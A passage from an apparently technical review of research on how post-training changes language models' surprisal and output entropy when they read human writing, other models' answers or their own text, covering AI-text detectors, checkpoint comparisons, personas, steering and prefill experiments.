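Neither study compares a model after SFT with the same model after DPO or reinforcement learning. Released models labeled "instruction-tuned" or "reasoning" may have gone through several of these stages. Two other experiments vary the training objective, and both support the theory.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on human responses from Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of their dataset. Centaur predicted people better on tasks absent from its training data, with an average *d* of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. Supervised training on what people did can thus make other people's behaviour less surprising, as the SFT objective implies. However, Centaur was trained and tested on the same kind of experimental transcripts. InstructGPT's training on ordinary answers made other people's answers more surprising after the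 first pass.

Kang and colleagues cite an experiment on reward training by Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in which a model learned to simulate human dialogue by maximizing a judge's scores. Its replies scored better, but it assigned lower probability to the replies people had really given. The formula for reward training predicts this whenever human replies score lower than the model's own. The experiment matches the common account more closely than any before-and-after comparison of released models does. However, the task was again to imitate a person, and the effect might not have appeared if the judge had scored real replies as highly as they deserved.

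### Human, base and tuned continuations of the same openings

Kang and colleagues' human texts are mostly short and informal. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, used longer texts: news articles, college essays, opinion pieces, fiction and scientific abstracts. They had a base model and its post-trained version each continue the opening of a human text, and kept only continuations within 20% of the human continuation's length. They measured how closely the continuations resembled human writing and how often software identified them as machine-written, but not how surprising the human continuation was to either model.

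They measured resemblance with a searchable index of text published before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that appears in the index, then averaged the run lengths. For example, if a five-word continuation appears in the index in full, its words score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, for an average of 3. Human continuations scored highest in every genre, followed by those from base models and then those from tuned models. The order was the same for the share of words that fall inside a matching run of at least ten words.

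The high human scores are partly an artefact, since some of the human texts or close copies of them may be in the index. The comparison between base and tuned models is less exposed to this problem because both wrote new text from the same openings. In that comparison, tuned models reuse fewer of the word sequences that people have written before. This is evidence that tuning makes a model's output less like human text. The surprisal gap measures the difference in the other direction, by how improbable human text is under the model.

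The software showed a much larger difference. Pangram, a commercial detector and the most accurate in the study, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The detectors evidently respond largely to the style that post-training adds, since they rarely flagged the base models' continuations, which were also machine-written.

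Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag tuned text more often than base text. Anand and colleagues regard it as unreliable because it also flagged human text too often. The exception is still notable because Fast-DetectGPT relies on excess surprise. Text that has low surprisal under the tuned model that wrote it may not have low surprisal under a separate scoring model.

Prompting also explains some of the difference here, because the base models continued raw text while the tuned models received a chat prompt. When the researchers gave three pairs of models the same raw text, the tuned models were still flagged more often, by 90 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, 51 for Llama-3.1-8B and 31 for Qwen2.5-7B. The gap for Qwen2.5-7B in particular is far smaller than the gap of more than 80 points that the two best detectors showed across all the models. A tuned model evidently writes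 more like a base model if nothing in the context marks the text as a conversation. Anand and colleagues add that they cannot tell from their comparison which part of post-training creates the style.

### Why outside detection is only indirect evidence

An outside detector analyzes a tuned model's text without using the probabilities that the tuned model would assign to human writing. For example, DivEye, a detector by Basani and Chen, by default computes a text's surprisals with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and reduces them to nine numbers. Four describe the surprisals' overall distribution, two describe the changes from one token to the next, and three describe how those changes vary. A classifier trained on labelled human and machine texts then uses these numbers to decide whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

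The choice of scoring model makes little difference. On a benchmark that mixes many subjects and text generators, DivEye's AUROC was 0.88 with GPT-2 and 0.91 with Llama-3.1-8B, so the signal must be a property of the texts that can be measured with quite different models. Much of the signal is unrelated to average surprisal. The three features that describe how token-to-token changes in surprisal vary contributed 39% of the classifier's measured feature importance, more than the four that describe the overall distribution of surprisal. Post-training could make a model's text easier to detect by making these changes more regular, without changing the model's average surprisal at human text.

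A tuned model's text can be easy to detect even when the surprisal gap is very small. Suppose a tuned model writes exactly as people do, except that it ends 99% of its replies with an offer of further help, which people never make. A detector that checks only for this offer catches 99% of the model's replies and flags no human replies. In a 200-token human reply, the missing offer adds 4.6 nats to the model's surprisal, all at the end, which averages to about 0.02 nats per token.

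The reverse can happen too. The writer from the first section uses each of two words half the time, while a tuned model might give them probabilities of 90% and 10%. An outside model that gives both words equal probability has a surprisal of 0.69 nats at every token, so its average surprisal can't distinguish the person's text from the tuned model's. The tuned model's average surprisal is 1.20 nats at the person's words and 0.33 at its own.

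Detection does put a lower limit on the KL divergence. Sorting texts into flagged and unflagged discards information, and discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence. Suppose that a detector flags 98.5% of a tuned model's texts and 2% of human texts that continue the same openings. The divergence from the human texts to the model's is then at least

0.98 ln(0.98/0.015) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.985) ≈ 4.0 nats.

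That is the total for a whole text, which is 0.013 nats per token if the text has 300 tokens. On Reddit, the surprisal of real messages rose by 0.2 to 2.2 nats per token, so even an excellent detector's accuracy barely narrows down the size of the effect.

Detection rates also stop being useful for comparing models once they approach 100%. In a further test by Anand and colleagues, Pangram flagged between 95.6% and 100% of the text from each of 11 tuned models, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. Surprisal has no upper limit, so it can still show differences between models. On the same Reddit messages, it was 2.3 nats per token higher in the tuned Qwen3-8B than in the tuned Mistral.

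## Models reading their own text and other models' text

The Reddit comparison used text written by people. Text in an assistant's turn can also come from another chat model, such as when a developer switches models mid-conversation. Asvin G. and Lindsey studied how a model's predictions change in that case. They expected a model that writes its own future input to behave differently from one that only predicts other people's text. The first kind of model could reduce the noise that random sampling adds to its replies by keeping its predictions concentrated. A base model gets no such benefit during pretraining, because its predictions never become its input.

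The experiment compared a model's output entropy while it read its own text with its output entropy while it read text it did not write. The difference is the reading-entropy gap. The experiment did not measure the probability the model assigned to the text it did not write.

### What output entropy leaves out

A model's output entropy at a given position depends only on the tokens before it, so inserting an unexpected word into a text can change the entropy only at later positions. If the model predicts the rest of the text as confidently as it would have without the word, the insertion does not change its entropy while reading, however improbable the word was.

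The surprisal gap includes both the reading-entropy gap and the mean excess surprise on the inserted text. Suppose a model's own text averages 0.2 nats of both entropy and surprisal, and two inserted texts each average 1.2 nats of surprisal. On the first, the model's entropy stays at 0.2 nats, so it is as confident as usual but more often wrong. On the second, entropy rises to 1.2 nats, so the words are no more surprising than is normal for that level of uncertainty. The surprisal gap is 1.0 nats for both texts, but the reading-entropy gap is zero for the first and 1.0 nats for the second.

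The gaps in entropy and surprise probably tend to move together, because unexpected tokens usually make a model less certain about what follows. But neither gap can be calculated from the other. A model may have only slightly higher entropy when reading another assistant's answer than when reading its own, and still assign very low probability to many of the words in that answer.

### Five models read one another's answers

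Asvin G. and Lindsey gave the same 20 general questions, such as how vaccines work or how to make a good cup of coffee, to instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. Llama then read all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, and as plain text without a chat template. In each format, Llama's mean entropy was lowest on its own answers. The difference between its own answers and the others' was largest in the assistant's turn. Placing text in that turn also lowered entropy separately from the effect of authorship.

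The base version of Llama predicted the answers from every source almost equally well, which is evidence that Llama's answers are not simply easier to predict than the others. The base model wrote none of these answers, so the result does not show how well a base model predicts its own text.

As a stronger check, the other four models also read all the answers, this time only in the assistant's turn. Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If authorship made no difference and the five results were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 3,125.

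The full matrix also corrects for two effects that would distort a comparison based on one reader: some models write formulaic answers that every reader predicts easily, and some readers are more confident about everything. Averaging the gap over all five readers cancels both effects, because each model's answers count equally as own text and as other text. The remaining gap depends on the match between writer and reader.

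Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this match as implicit recognition, but it could also be familiarity. Post-training makes a certain kind of reply familiar, and the model's own replies are the closest examples of it. A model could be more confident on familiar text without representing who wrote it. The paper lists familiarity, meaning how much the model was trained on similar contexts, as a likely contributor alongside likelihood.

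The paper does not give the sampling temperature for the models' answers, and that temperature matters for the size of the gap. Base Llama's entropy gradually fell when it continued text at low temperatures, so sampling at a low temperature may have made each model's own answers unusually predictable to that model.

### How large the difference is

Three results from the paper are easy to confuse, although they compare very different texts.

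| Text compared with the model's own | Reading models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Off-policy" text, which the abstract does not specify further | Several families and sizes | Entropy on own text is 3–4 times lower |
| Web pages without a chat template | Llama-3.1-70B | Median of 0.02 nats on own chat, 1.74 on web pages |
| Other assistants' answers to the same questions | Three models of about 70B | Mean entropy on own text is 0.1–0.4 nats lower |

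The comparison with web pages gives by far the largest difference, but it changes the subject matter, the genre and the format along with the writer. It also uses medians, which don't reflect how uncertain a model is at its least certain positions. If entropy were 0.02 nats at nine positions out of ten and 2 nats at the tenth, the median would be 0.02 but the mean would be 0.22.

According to the abstract, the 3–4-fold ratio holds across model families and sizes. That claim cannot refer to the comparison with other assistants' answers, because the smallest models in the study showed essentially no advantage for their own text in that comparison. The ratio may come from another experiment, in which five models each conversed with a small Qwen model playing the user. All five had lower entropy on their own turns than on the user's, but here too the writer, the role and the kind of text all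 differ between the two sets of turns.

Other assistants' answers are the best stand-in for inserted assistant text because only the writer changes, while the question, format and kind of writing stay the same. A gap of 0.1–0.4 nats per token is small compared with the gap for web pages, but it may be large relative to a confident model's entropy on its own answers. For example, a model that averaged 0.10 nats per token on its own answers and 0.35 on another assistant's would have a gap of 0.25 nats, and its entropy would be 3.5 times as high on the inserted text.

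### Olmo 3 32B from base model to RLVR

To find out when the gap appears, Asvin G. and Lindsey ran the same kind of test on the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B. Each checkpoint read its own answers to the 20 questions and those of the five models from the matrix. The table compares each checkpoint's entropy on its own answers with its average entropy on the other models' answers.

| Checkpoint | Assistant's turn | User's turn | No template |
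|---|---|---|---|
| Base | about equal | about equal | about equal |
| After SFT | lower on own | higher on own | higher on own |
| After DPO | lower on own | lower on own | lower on own |
| After RLVR | lower on own, gap wider | lower on own, gap wider | lower on own, gap wider |

The SFT result is informative because the words are identical in all three formats. The checkpoint's answers were harder to predict than other models' answers in the user's turn but easier in the assistant's turn, even though whatever made them harder to predict was still present. Only the assistant's turn reproduces the conditions under which the checkpoint wrote the answers. The model gives the same words different probabilities in the other two formats, so it is not very surprising that the advantage disappears there.

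More surprisingly, after DPO the model had lower entropy on its own answers even without a template. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that DPO extends the effect beyond the assistant's turn because it reinforces answers for being preferred rather than predictable. They did not test this, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the DPO objective from that of the answer pairs Olmo's developers chose. RLVR then widened the gap modestly, mostly outside the assistant's turn.

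### Whether on-policy training is needed

A model can have lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text without on-policy training. This gap appears at SFT, before RLVR, which is the only one of the three stages that trains a model on its own samples. This is evidence against the view that narrowing and all its effects start with reinforcement learning. The 7B version of Olmo 3 also lost most of its sampled diversity at SFT.

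Work on distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities, also suggests that training on a model's own (on-policy) samples does not concentrate its predictions. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied the source of the training text and the direction of the KL divergence separately, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and larger Qwen3 teachers. Minimizing KL(teacher‖student) raised the student's entropy on its own mathematics answers, and minimizing KL(student‖teacher) lowered it. On-policy training gave slightly higher entropy than off-policy training, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. The student was very small, and the experiments measured its overall entropy without comparing its own text with text from other sources.

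In the Olmo result, SFT may merely have passed the effect on, because the main teachers for Olmo's reasoning line, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had already gone through reinforcement learning. The same test on a model fine-tuned only on human answers would settle this.

Asvin G. and Lindsey propose two reasons why off-policy training might be enough: developers select the training answers by outcome or preference, and they usually train the model only on the assistant's turns. Asvin G. and Lindsey conjecture that the second practice could start a cascade. Training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its replies contain fewer surprising tokens. Unsurprising input already lowers output entropy somewhat in base models, so the more predictable replies make the model even more confident. If this conjecture is right, the gap should widen over the course of a reply, which averages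 over whole answers cannot show. The cascade does not depend on who wrote the demonstrations, so human-written ones might also start it.

### Weak points of the stage test

The Olmo comparison is less convincing than the five-model matrix because the five other models did not read Olmo's answers, so it cannot correct for how predictable those answers are to models in general. The answers also change at every stage. If RLVR made Olmo write in a plainer style that is easier for any model to predict, entropy on its own text would fall and the gap would widen without any change in how Olmo reads.

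Changes in the text can affect measured entropy more than changes in the model. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student's entropy rose a great deal during training when measured on the text it was producing at each step, but fell from 4.99 to 3.99 nats on one fixed set of texts. The rise occurred mainly because the student began producing text where it was less certain.

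Measuring every checkpoint on the same texts solves the problem of the text changing between checkpoints. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), a study of models that carry out tasks on a computer, measured entropy both ways. Each checkpoint read 200 transcripts of its own work, and then all checkpoints read one shared set of 200. The two measurements ranked the main training methods in the same order, so results are not always misleading when each checkpoint reads different text. The equivalent in the Olmo test would be for all four checkpoints to read one another's answers. If the base model also had lower entropy on the RLVR answers than on the SFT answers, the answers themselves would have become easier.

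The base checkpoint poses its own problem because a base model may not answer a bare question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares training stages in Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The researchers had to put three worked examples before each question to get stable answers from the base models. Base models copy the examples' formatting, so the researchers ran one version with the examples' lists and emphasis and another without them. Asvin G. and Lindsey do not explain how they obtained answers from Olmo's base checkpoint. A rambling continuation and a tidy answer modelled on examples would both count as the base model's own text, but their entropy could easily differ by more than the gap being measured.

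It is also unclear which version of Olmo 3 32B they used. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) includes SFT and DPO checkpoints at this size from both the reasoning line (Think) and the Instruct line. According to *Hey, guess what*, the original 32B model's reasoning cannot be switched off, and the 32B Instruct model belongs to the later Olmo 3.1 release.

If the test used the Think line, the pattern after SFT could simply be due to missing reasoning. SFT would have trained the model to begin an assistant's turn with reasoning, and the other models' answers have none, so they would be out of place only in that turn. The model wouldn't need to recognize anything about its own writing. If the test used the Instruct line, "after SFT" may cover two rounds of fine-tuning, as it does in the 7B models that Karouzos and colleagues studied.

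The comparison texts come from assistants released in 2023 and 2024, whereas Olmo 3 was released in 2025 and learned from newer models. Part of the gap may therefore reflect changes in how chat models write. Answers from QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1 would have been a harder test, since SFT should have made Olmo especially good at predicting their writing. If Olmo still had lower entropy on its own answers than on its teachers', familiarity with the style would be a weaker explanation for the gap.

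The stage test included no text written by people, so it cannot show whether the gap for human writing also appears at SFT, which the common account is about. It also used only 20 questions, mostly requests for explanations of science or history. The answers contain thousands of tokens, but tokens from one answer are not independent, so a few unusual questions could noticeably change an average difference of 0.1 nats.

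### The same text in different roles

Nobody appears to have repeated the five-model matrix since its publication in May 2026. The closest independent work covers only the effect of placing text in the assistant's turn. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in an assistant message, a user message or a system message, which carries the developer's instructions, and compared the predictions of 25 open chat models from 14 developers. The texts were neutral descriptions of about 50 to 65 tokens that none of the models had written.

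At each position, the study computed the KL divergence between a model's predictions in two roles, then divided the divergence between assistant and other roles by the divergence between user and system. A ratio of 1 means that predictions in the assistant role differ from those in the other roles as much as user and system predictions differ from each other. The study also tested whether the models' internal activations set the assistant version apart, and 13 of the 25 models met its criterion. The median ratio was 0.46 in the 12 models that did not. Among the 13 that did, it was 1.3 for the six that could not identify which message was theirs and 5.1 for the seven that could.

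Li and colleagues compared the effect of moving a text from the user's turn to the assistant's with the effect of changing one ordinary word in the sentence introducing it, such as "hospital" to "school". In the 12 models without the internal difference, changing the word typically altered the predictions 81% as much as moving the text. In the seven models that could identify their messages, it typically altered them 8% as much.

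These results support part of Asvin G. and Lindsey's findings but limit how far one can generalize them. Many models predict differently in the assistant's turn, even when the words are the same. For about half of the models, though, the assistant's turn is hardly special, even though all of them are post-trained chat models. That half includes OLMo-2-13B, which is from an earlier generation of the family used in the stage test, although it met a looser version of the criterion. A KL divergence also shows only that two distributions differ, not whether the one in the assistant's turn has lower entropy.

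Some of the difference may come from formatting. When reasoning is off, the template of Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning section to earlier assistant messages. The activations distinguished the assistant's message at all 64 layers with that section present, but at only 9 when Li and colleagues removed it. With reasoning on, they still distinguished it at 51 layers without the section. If the Olmo test used the Think models, this makes it more plausible that an expected reasoning section contributed to its result.

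Qwen3.8-27B showed the internal difference, but Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which have the same architecture, did not. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference develops during training that rewards a model for keeping its own records apart from outside information, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with tools. They recommend comparing checkpoints before and after such training. Their explanation seems to conflict with the role effect that appeared in Olmo 3 after SFT alone, but the two studies measured different things, so both could be right.

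Tool use would also be a harder test of the reading-entropy gap, because the model's own words alternate with files and program output. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not study tool use, but *ProCredit* (2026) reports related measurements of the entropy of models' output just after they receive feedback from a tool. In a 9B model, error messages raised entropy near the start of the next turn, and entropy was almost back to its usual level by the end of the 120 tokens measured. The rise may have come from the need to change plans after an error rather than from reading text the model did not write.

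### Model size

Asvin G. and Lindsey also compared 11 instruction-tuned models in four size classes, again using the five sets of answers from the matrix as the other text. At about 2B parameters, a model's entropy was roughly the same on its own answers as on the others, or slightly higher. With each larger size class, entropy on the model's own answers fell relative to entropy on the others, and at about 70B it was 0.1–0.4 nats lower.

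A small model may have less of an advantage on its own text for reasons unrelated to recognition. The comparison answers all came from models with at least 27 billion parameters. A 2B model's own answers were probably clumsier than these, and coherent text may be easier to predict. The 70B models, by contrast, read answers from comparable models. A fairer test would have models of each size read one another's answers, so that differences in text quality cancel as they do in the matrix.

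Each size class contained only two or three models, and only Qwen 2.5 appeared in all four. Among the others, models of different sizes usually also differed in developer and training data. Li and colleagues found that their measure of how far a model distinguishes its own role was much less closely related to size (a rank correlation of 0.42 with total parameters). Two 9B models showed the internal difference at every layer, while five models of 27B to 36B did not meet the criterion. Scale may make the effect more likely but evidently does not guarantee it, and training can produce a related effect in quite small models.

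### Personas

Asvin G. and Lindsey repeated the five-model matrix with a system message telling every model to write as a pirate, and again with one telling every model to write as a scientist. These instructions change a model's style without changing its parameters. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect extends beyond the default style of a chat assistant.

Llama-3.1-70B then wrote text under eight personas and read each text under all eight. Entropy was lowest when the writing and reading personas were both the default assistant, slightly higher when they were both the same other persona, and higher still when they differed. This pattern was much weaker in the base model.

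The same parameters produced every text in that experiment, so authorship alone does not determine how confidently a model reads. If a model writes a reply when told to be a pirate, and someone copies that reply into a conversation without the instruction, the model is reading its own text in a context where it probably would not have written it. A developer who edits the system message halfway through a conversation can likewise make the model's earlier replies look partly like text it did not write, without changing them.

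*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) extended the persona experiments to 22 characters on the same Llama model. Each character wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles, and the model read every summary both as the character that wrote it and as the default assistant. The text was the same under both prompts, so this comparison avoids the changing answers that complicate the Olmo test. Entropy rose more from character to assistant for characters whose internal activations were further from the default assistant's, with a correlation of 0.66. The study shares an author and a model with the original work, so it adds detail to the earlier result more than it confirms it.

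The paper also reports very low entropy on memorized passages, including Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, much as Mudireddy and colleagues found for *Alice in Wonderland*.

One small experiment in the paper measured surprisal directly. Playing a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, Llama answered a question about looking at the stars. G. then scored each answer under its original instruction and under a generic instruction to be a helpful assistant. Over roughly the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times higher under the generic instruction. The gap had narrowed by the 80th token, presumably because the answer had by then revealed which character was speaking.

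Both curves start implausibly high, at 15 to 22 nats for the first token. G. attributes this to uncertainty about how a reply will begin, but even complete uncertainty over a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens gives only 12.2 nats. A model sampling normally would produce a token with a surprisal of 15 nats about once in three million draws. The calculation probably scored text the model had not sampled, such as part of the template. Each point is an average that includes the first token, so if both curves contain this error, their ratio looks smaller than it is.

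A model can adjust to an unfamiliar style within a few dozen tokens, so its average surprise over a long inserted reply may greatly understate its surprise at the opening.

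## Experiments that change a token, a prefill or an internal signal

Texts by different writers differ in wording, content and quality as well as in how much they surprise a model, so comparing them cannot show that surprise itself raises output entropy. To test that, researchers have to change the surprise while keeping as much else as possible constant. Asvin G. and Lindsey tried this with Llama-3.1-70B, first by appending single tokens to a fixed context and then by altering the model's internal activations.

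### One appended token

For a fixed context, the model's next-token distribution has entropy H. The researchers appended one token from this distribution, with surprisal S, and recorded the entropy H′ of the model's next distribution. They did this for 20 tokens from the same context, ranging from the most likely to surprising but still plausible ones. In the paper's example, the most likely word is "were", and the alternatives include "lived" and "built". Because the context stays the same, any difference in H′ comes from the choice of token.

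They ran the test on the instruction-tuned model with 20 chat prompts, on the same model with 50 passages of web text and no chat template, and on the base model with 50 web passages. Each time, the results roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β, where ΔH = H′ − H.

The left side is the change in entropy as a fraction of its old value, so −0.4 means a fall of 40%. The relative excess surprise from earlier, (S − H)/H, is 0 if the token is as surprising as expected and 1 if it is twice as surprising as expected. The slope *a* measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and the intercept β is the fractional change in entropy after a token with no excess surprise.

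Multiplying by H and rearranging makes the relation easier to interpret:

H′ ≈ aS + (1 − a + β)H.

If β is zero, the model's next entropy is a weighted average of the surprisal of the latest token and the model's previous entropy. A negative β lowers the next entropy regardless of which token came.

The slope was similar in all three conditions. The intercept was near zero on web text for both the base and the tuned model, but strongly negative with the chat template. Post-training therefore seems to have left the response to surprise largely unchanged and added a separate decline in entropy that appears only in a chat.

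The next table shows the effect for a starting entropy of 1 nat. It uses invented coefficients, with *a* set to 0.3 throughout and β set to 0 for web text and −0.4 for chat.

| Probability of the appended token | S | H′, web text | H′, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 37% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 1.60 | 1.20 |

With these chat coefficients, entropy falls after any token with a surprisal below about 2.3 nats (a probability above 10%). An inserted word could be more than twice as surprising as expected and still lower entropy, so a fall in entropy after a word is poor evidence that the model generated it.

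When the model samples its own tokens at temperature 1, excess surprise averages zero, so the slope term drops out and the average fractional change in entropy equals the intercept, β. A strongly negative β cannot hold throughout a reply, because the model would soon have almost no uncertainty left. At −40% per token, an entropy of 1 nat would fall to 0.006 nats after ten tokens.

The intercept may instead reflect how replies begin. According to the paper, the chat measurements come from the end of the prompt, just before the reply starts, although "were" and "lived" look more like words from the middle of a sentence. If the web passages ended at arbitrary points, the chat and web measurements differ in position as well as in template. Measuring the intercept at many points inside replies would separate the effect of position from that of the template.

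The fit also pools contexts with very different entropies, and H is the denominator on both sides. Contexts with near-zero entropy produce extreme values of both fractions, which can create or exaggerate a linear relation. Fitting each context separately would avoid the problem, because H would then be constant.

Even within one context, tokens that differ in surprisal also differ in meaning. An odd verb may begin a sentence that any reader would find hard to continue, while an unexpected first name may make the surname almost certain. In the experiment in *LLM Probability Concentration*, whenever the base model Llama-3-70B was unsure of the next word, the much smaller aligned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one. The paper treats these words as improbable for the base model, yet the base model's entropy fell quickly after them. Nearly every word is improbable at such uncertain positions,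 so the excess surprise may have been small. Still, a word that indicates what kind of text will follow can evidently lower entropy even when the word itself is not expected.

### Drift along a text

The relation explains the earlier finding that base Llama's entropy declines along a passage sampled at low temperature. Such text has negative excess surprise on average, so each token tends to lower the entropy of the next prediction. In the worked example, sampling at a temperature of one third gave an average excess of −17% of the entropy. With the invented slope of 0.3 and no intercept, entropy would fall by about 5% per token, and it would halve in 13 tokens if the excess stayed at the same proportion.

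*Mirostat* (2020) had already described this kind of drift with two other sampling restrictions. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. When k or p was small, average surprisal fell as the text got longer and repetition increased, which the paper calls a boredom trap. When k or p was large, surprisal rose and the text became incoherent, which it calls a confusion trap. Surprisal in human text settled at a steady level.

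Those repetitions suggest another explanation for falling entropy. Once a passage starts to loop, the model can copy the next words from its context, so its predictions would sharpen even if it did not respond to surprise itself. The low-temperature experiment with Llama does not rule this out.

The drift matters for post-training because Asvin G. and Lindsey propose a cascade that relies on it, in which a model trained to be confident in assistant turns becomes more confident by reading its own unsurprising replies. Their equation makes this doubtful at temperature 1. A more confident model produces tokens that surprise it less, but it also expects less surprise, so the average difference between actual and expected surprise is still zero.

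If one token has a probability of 97%, three others have 1% each, and the slope is 0.3, sampling the common token lowers entropy by a quarter, and sampling a rare one multiplies it by almost nine. Weighted by how often the tokens occur, these changes cancel. The cascade can therefore occur at temperature 1 only if entropy responds less to very surprising tokens than a straight line implies, or if the intercept is already negative. At low temperatures it needs neither condition. People often run chat models below temperature 1, so the cascade could occur in use but not in a test that samples at 1.

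### Replacing a longer stretch of text

Two other research groups changed whole passages. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's answer with random tokens and let it continue. They tested three pairs of base and tuned models. Entropy jumped where the random tokens ended and then generally declined again, in base and tuned models alike. Tuned models stayed at a lower level and returned to it faster. (Qwen3-4B-Instruct was hard to assess, because its entropy was only about 0.1–0.3 nats to begin with.)

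This confirms that input the model did not write can raise its entropy, and that the effect fades as the model generates more of its own text. It is weaker evidence about surprise, because the random tokens replaced 60 relevant tokens at the beginning, and any predictor would be less certain without them.

The same paper also tests a setting closer to how assistants now work. Each prompt contains a task (such as a robot carrying a fragile package through a warehouse), a plan, and one message from the environment. The message reports normal progress, reports an event that disrupts the plan, or consists of random characters. Compared with normal progress, both the disruptive event and the random characters raised the entropy of the model's next step. The rise was smallest in the most heavily tuned models, where it was sometimes close to zero.

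Tuned models may still respond to surprise as strongly as base models do. The paper measures the branching factor, *e* raised to the average entropy, which compresses changes at low entropy. A 20% rise from 1.5 nats adds 1.6 to the branching factor, while a 20% rise from 0.2 nats adds only 0.05. Similar slopes in base and tuned models, as in the appended-token test, would therefore produce this pattern.

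Fluent text from another model approximates an inserted reply better than random tokens do. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B continue mathematics solutions that began with reasoning from either Gemma-2-2B or Qwen itself. Qwen's entropy was substantially higher in the first steps after Gemma's reasoning than after its own, and the difference faded as the solution went on. GRPO lowered entropy after both kinds of opening, but the difference in the early steps remained.

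The comparison is a single example that the researchers chose as representative, and a 2B model's reasoning may be harder for any reader to follow. Still, the difference appeared in a base model, before reinforcement learning, whereas the base checkpoint of Olmo 3 had shown no such advantage for its own answers. Mathematics may differ from general explanations, or Gemma's weaker reasoning may account for the whole effect.

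Shen and colleagues then used the openings from another model during training, attaching them to a fifth of the prompts in their main runs. Early in training, entropy stayed higher than under ordinary GRPO, and higher still when they attached the openings more often. It later converged to about the same level, so the openings delayed the narrowing caused by reinforcement learning but did not prevent it.

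### Steering internal signals

Appending a token changes everything the model computes afterwards. Steering is more selective because the experimenter adds a chosen set of numbers to the model's activations (the values it computes for each token at each layer) without changing the text.

Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted activations into bins by the surprisal of the token the model had just read, and averaged each bin. Subtracting the overall average from a bin's average gives a direction that tracks incoming surprise. They added half of this difference to the activations in the first 40 of Llama's 80 layers. Steering towards the high-surprise bins raised output entropy, and steering towards the low-surprise bins lowered it. The fall in entropy is the more convincing result, because random damage to the activations would be unlikely to make a model more confident.

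They built directions for output entropy in the same way, using bins that ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats. If these directions controlled entropy, steering from the lowest bin to the highest should have raised it by about 0.93 nats. It changed by 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 nats on web text. The activations evidently contain information about how uncertain the next prediction will be, but changing that information hardly affects that uncertainty.

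The two tests used different layers and strengths. For the entropy directions, the researchers added one and a half times the displacement, but only at layers 4 to 20. Displacement times the number of layers comes to 25.5, compared with 20 in the surprise test, so a weak push is not the obvious explanation for the small effect. A more plausible explanation is that the model could recompute its uncertainty from the unchanged text in layers 21 onwards, which were not steered. Steering both quantities at the same layers and strengths would settle this.

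Steering shows that activity along the surprise directions is enough to change output entropy, but not that the model's lower entropy on its own text depends on them. Testing this would require removing the surprise signal while the model reads its own and other models' replies, and checking whether the reading-entropy gap shrinks. The high-surprise bins also contain particular kinds of token, probably many names and numbers, so the directions may encode more than surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey claim to have traced only part of the effect, and they leave open how the surprise signal changes entropy.

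There may also be more than one such signal. Steering worked with directions computed from the base model on web text and with directions computed from the tuned model on its own replies, although the two sets were nearly at right angles. The tuned model also read conversations in the same chat format with either its own replies or replies by Qwen-2.5-3B in the assistant's turn, and the directions from these two kinds of reply were almost as different. The model's internal state therefore depends on the source of the text even when the format is fixed. The model may be recognizing its own writing, or the few surprising tokens in its own replies may simply be of a different kind than those in Qwen's.

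*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small and other models. These neurons have large output weights but do little to favour one token over another. Much of their effect passes through the model's normalization step, which rescales the activations, so they can make the whole distribution sharper or flatter. The failure of one entropy direction in Llama therefore doesn't suggest that models lack internal controls for entropy.

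### Topic commitment and off-topic prefills

Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts to measure how certain a model is about its topic, as opposed to its next word. In each pair, one prompt leaves the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other specifies it, such as a request to describe haggis. The other pairs cover sports, philosophers, inventions and similar subjects.

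The paper sampled 50 answers to each open prompt at temperature 1. In all eight domains, the instruct model chose its most common topic more often than the base model did, and it named fewer topics overall. The paper describes this as commitment to a topic before the first word. The samples show that the topic is fairly predictable from the prompt alone, but that could be true without the model having stored a plan. Another experiment gives better evidence for a stored plan: altering the model's cached record of the user's prompt changed its verdict on whether someone had prefilled the answer.

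Next, the researchers tested what happens when a prefill imposes a different topic. They took the first few tokens of each model's answer to the specific prompt, for example "Haggis is", and placed them at the start of the reply to either prompt. These words are what the model would have written after the request to describe haggis, but they override its own choice of topic after the open request. The researchers sampled ten continuations per condition and averaged the output entropy over tokens 6 to 300.

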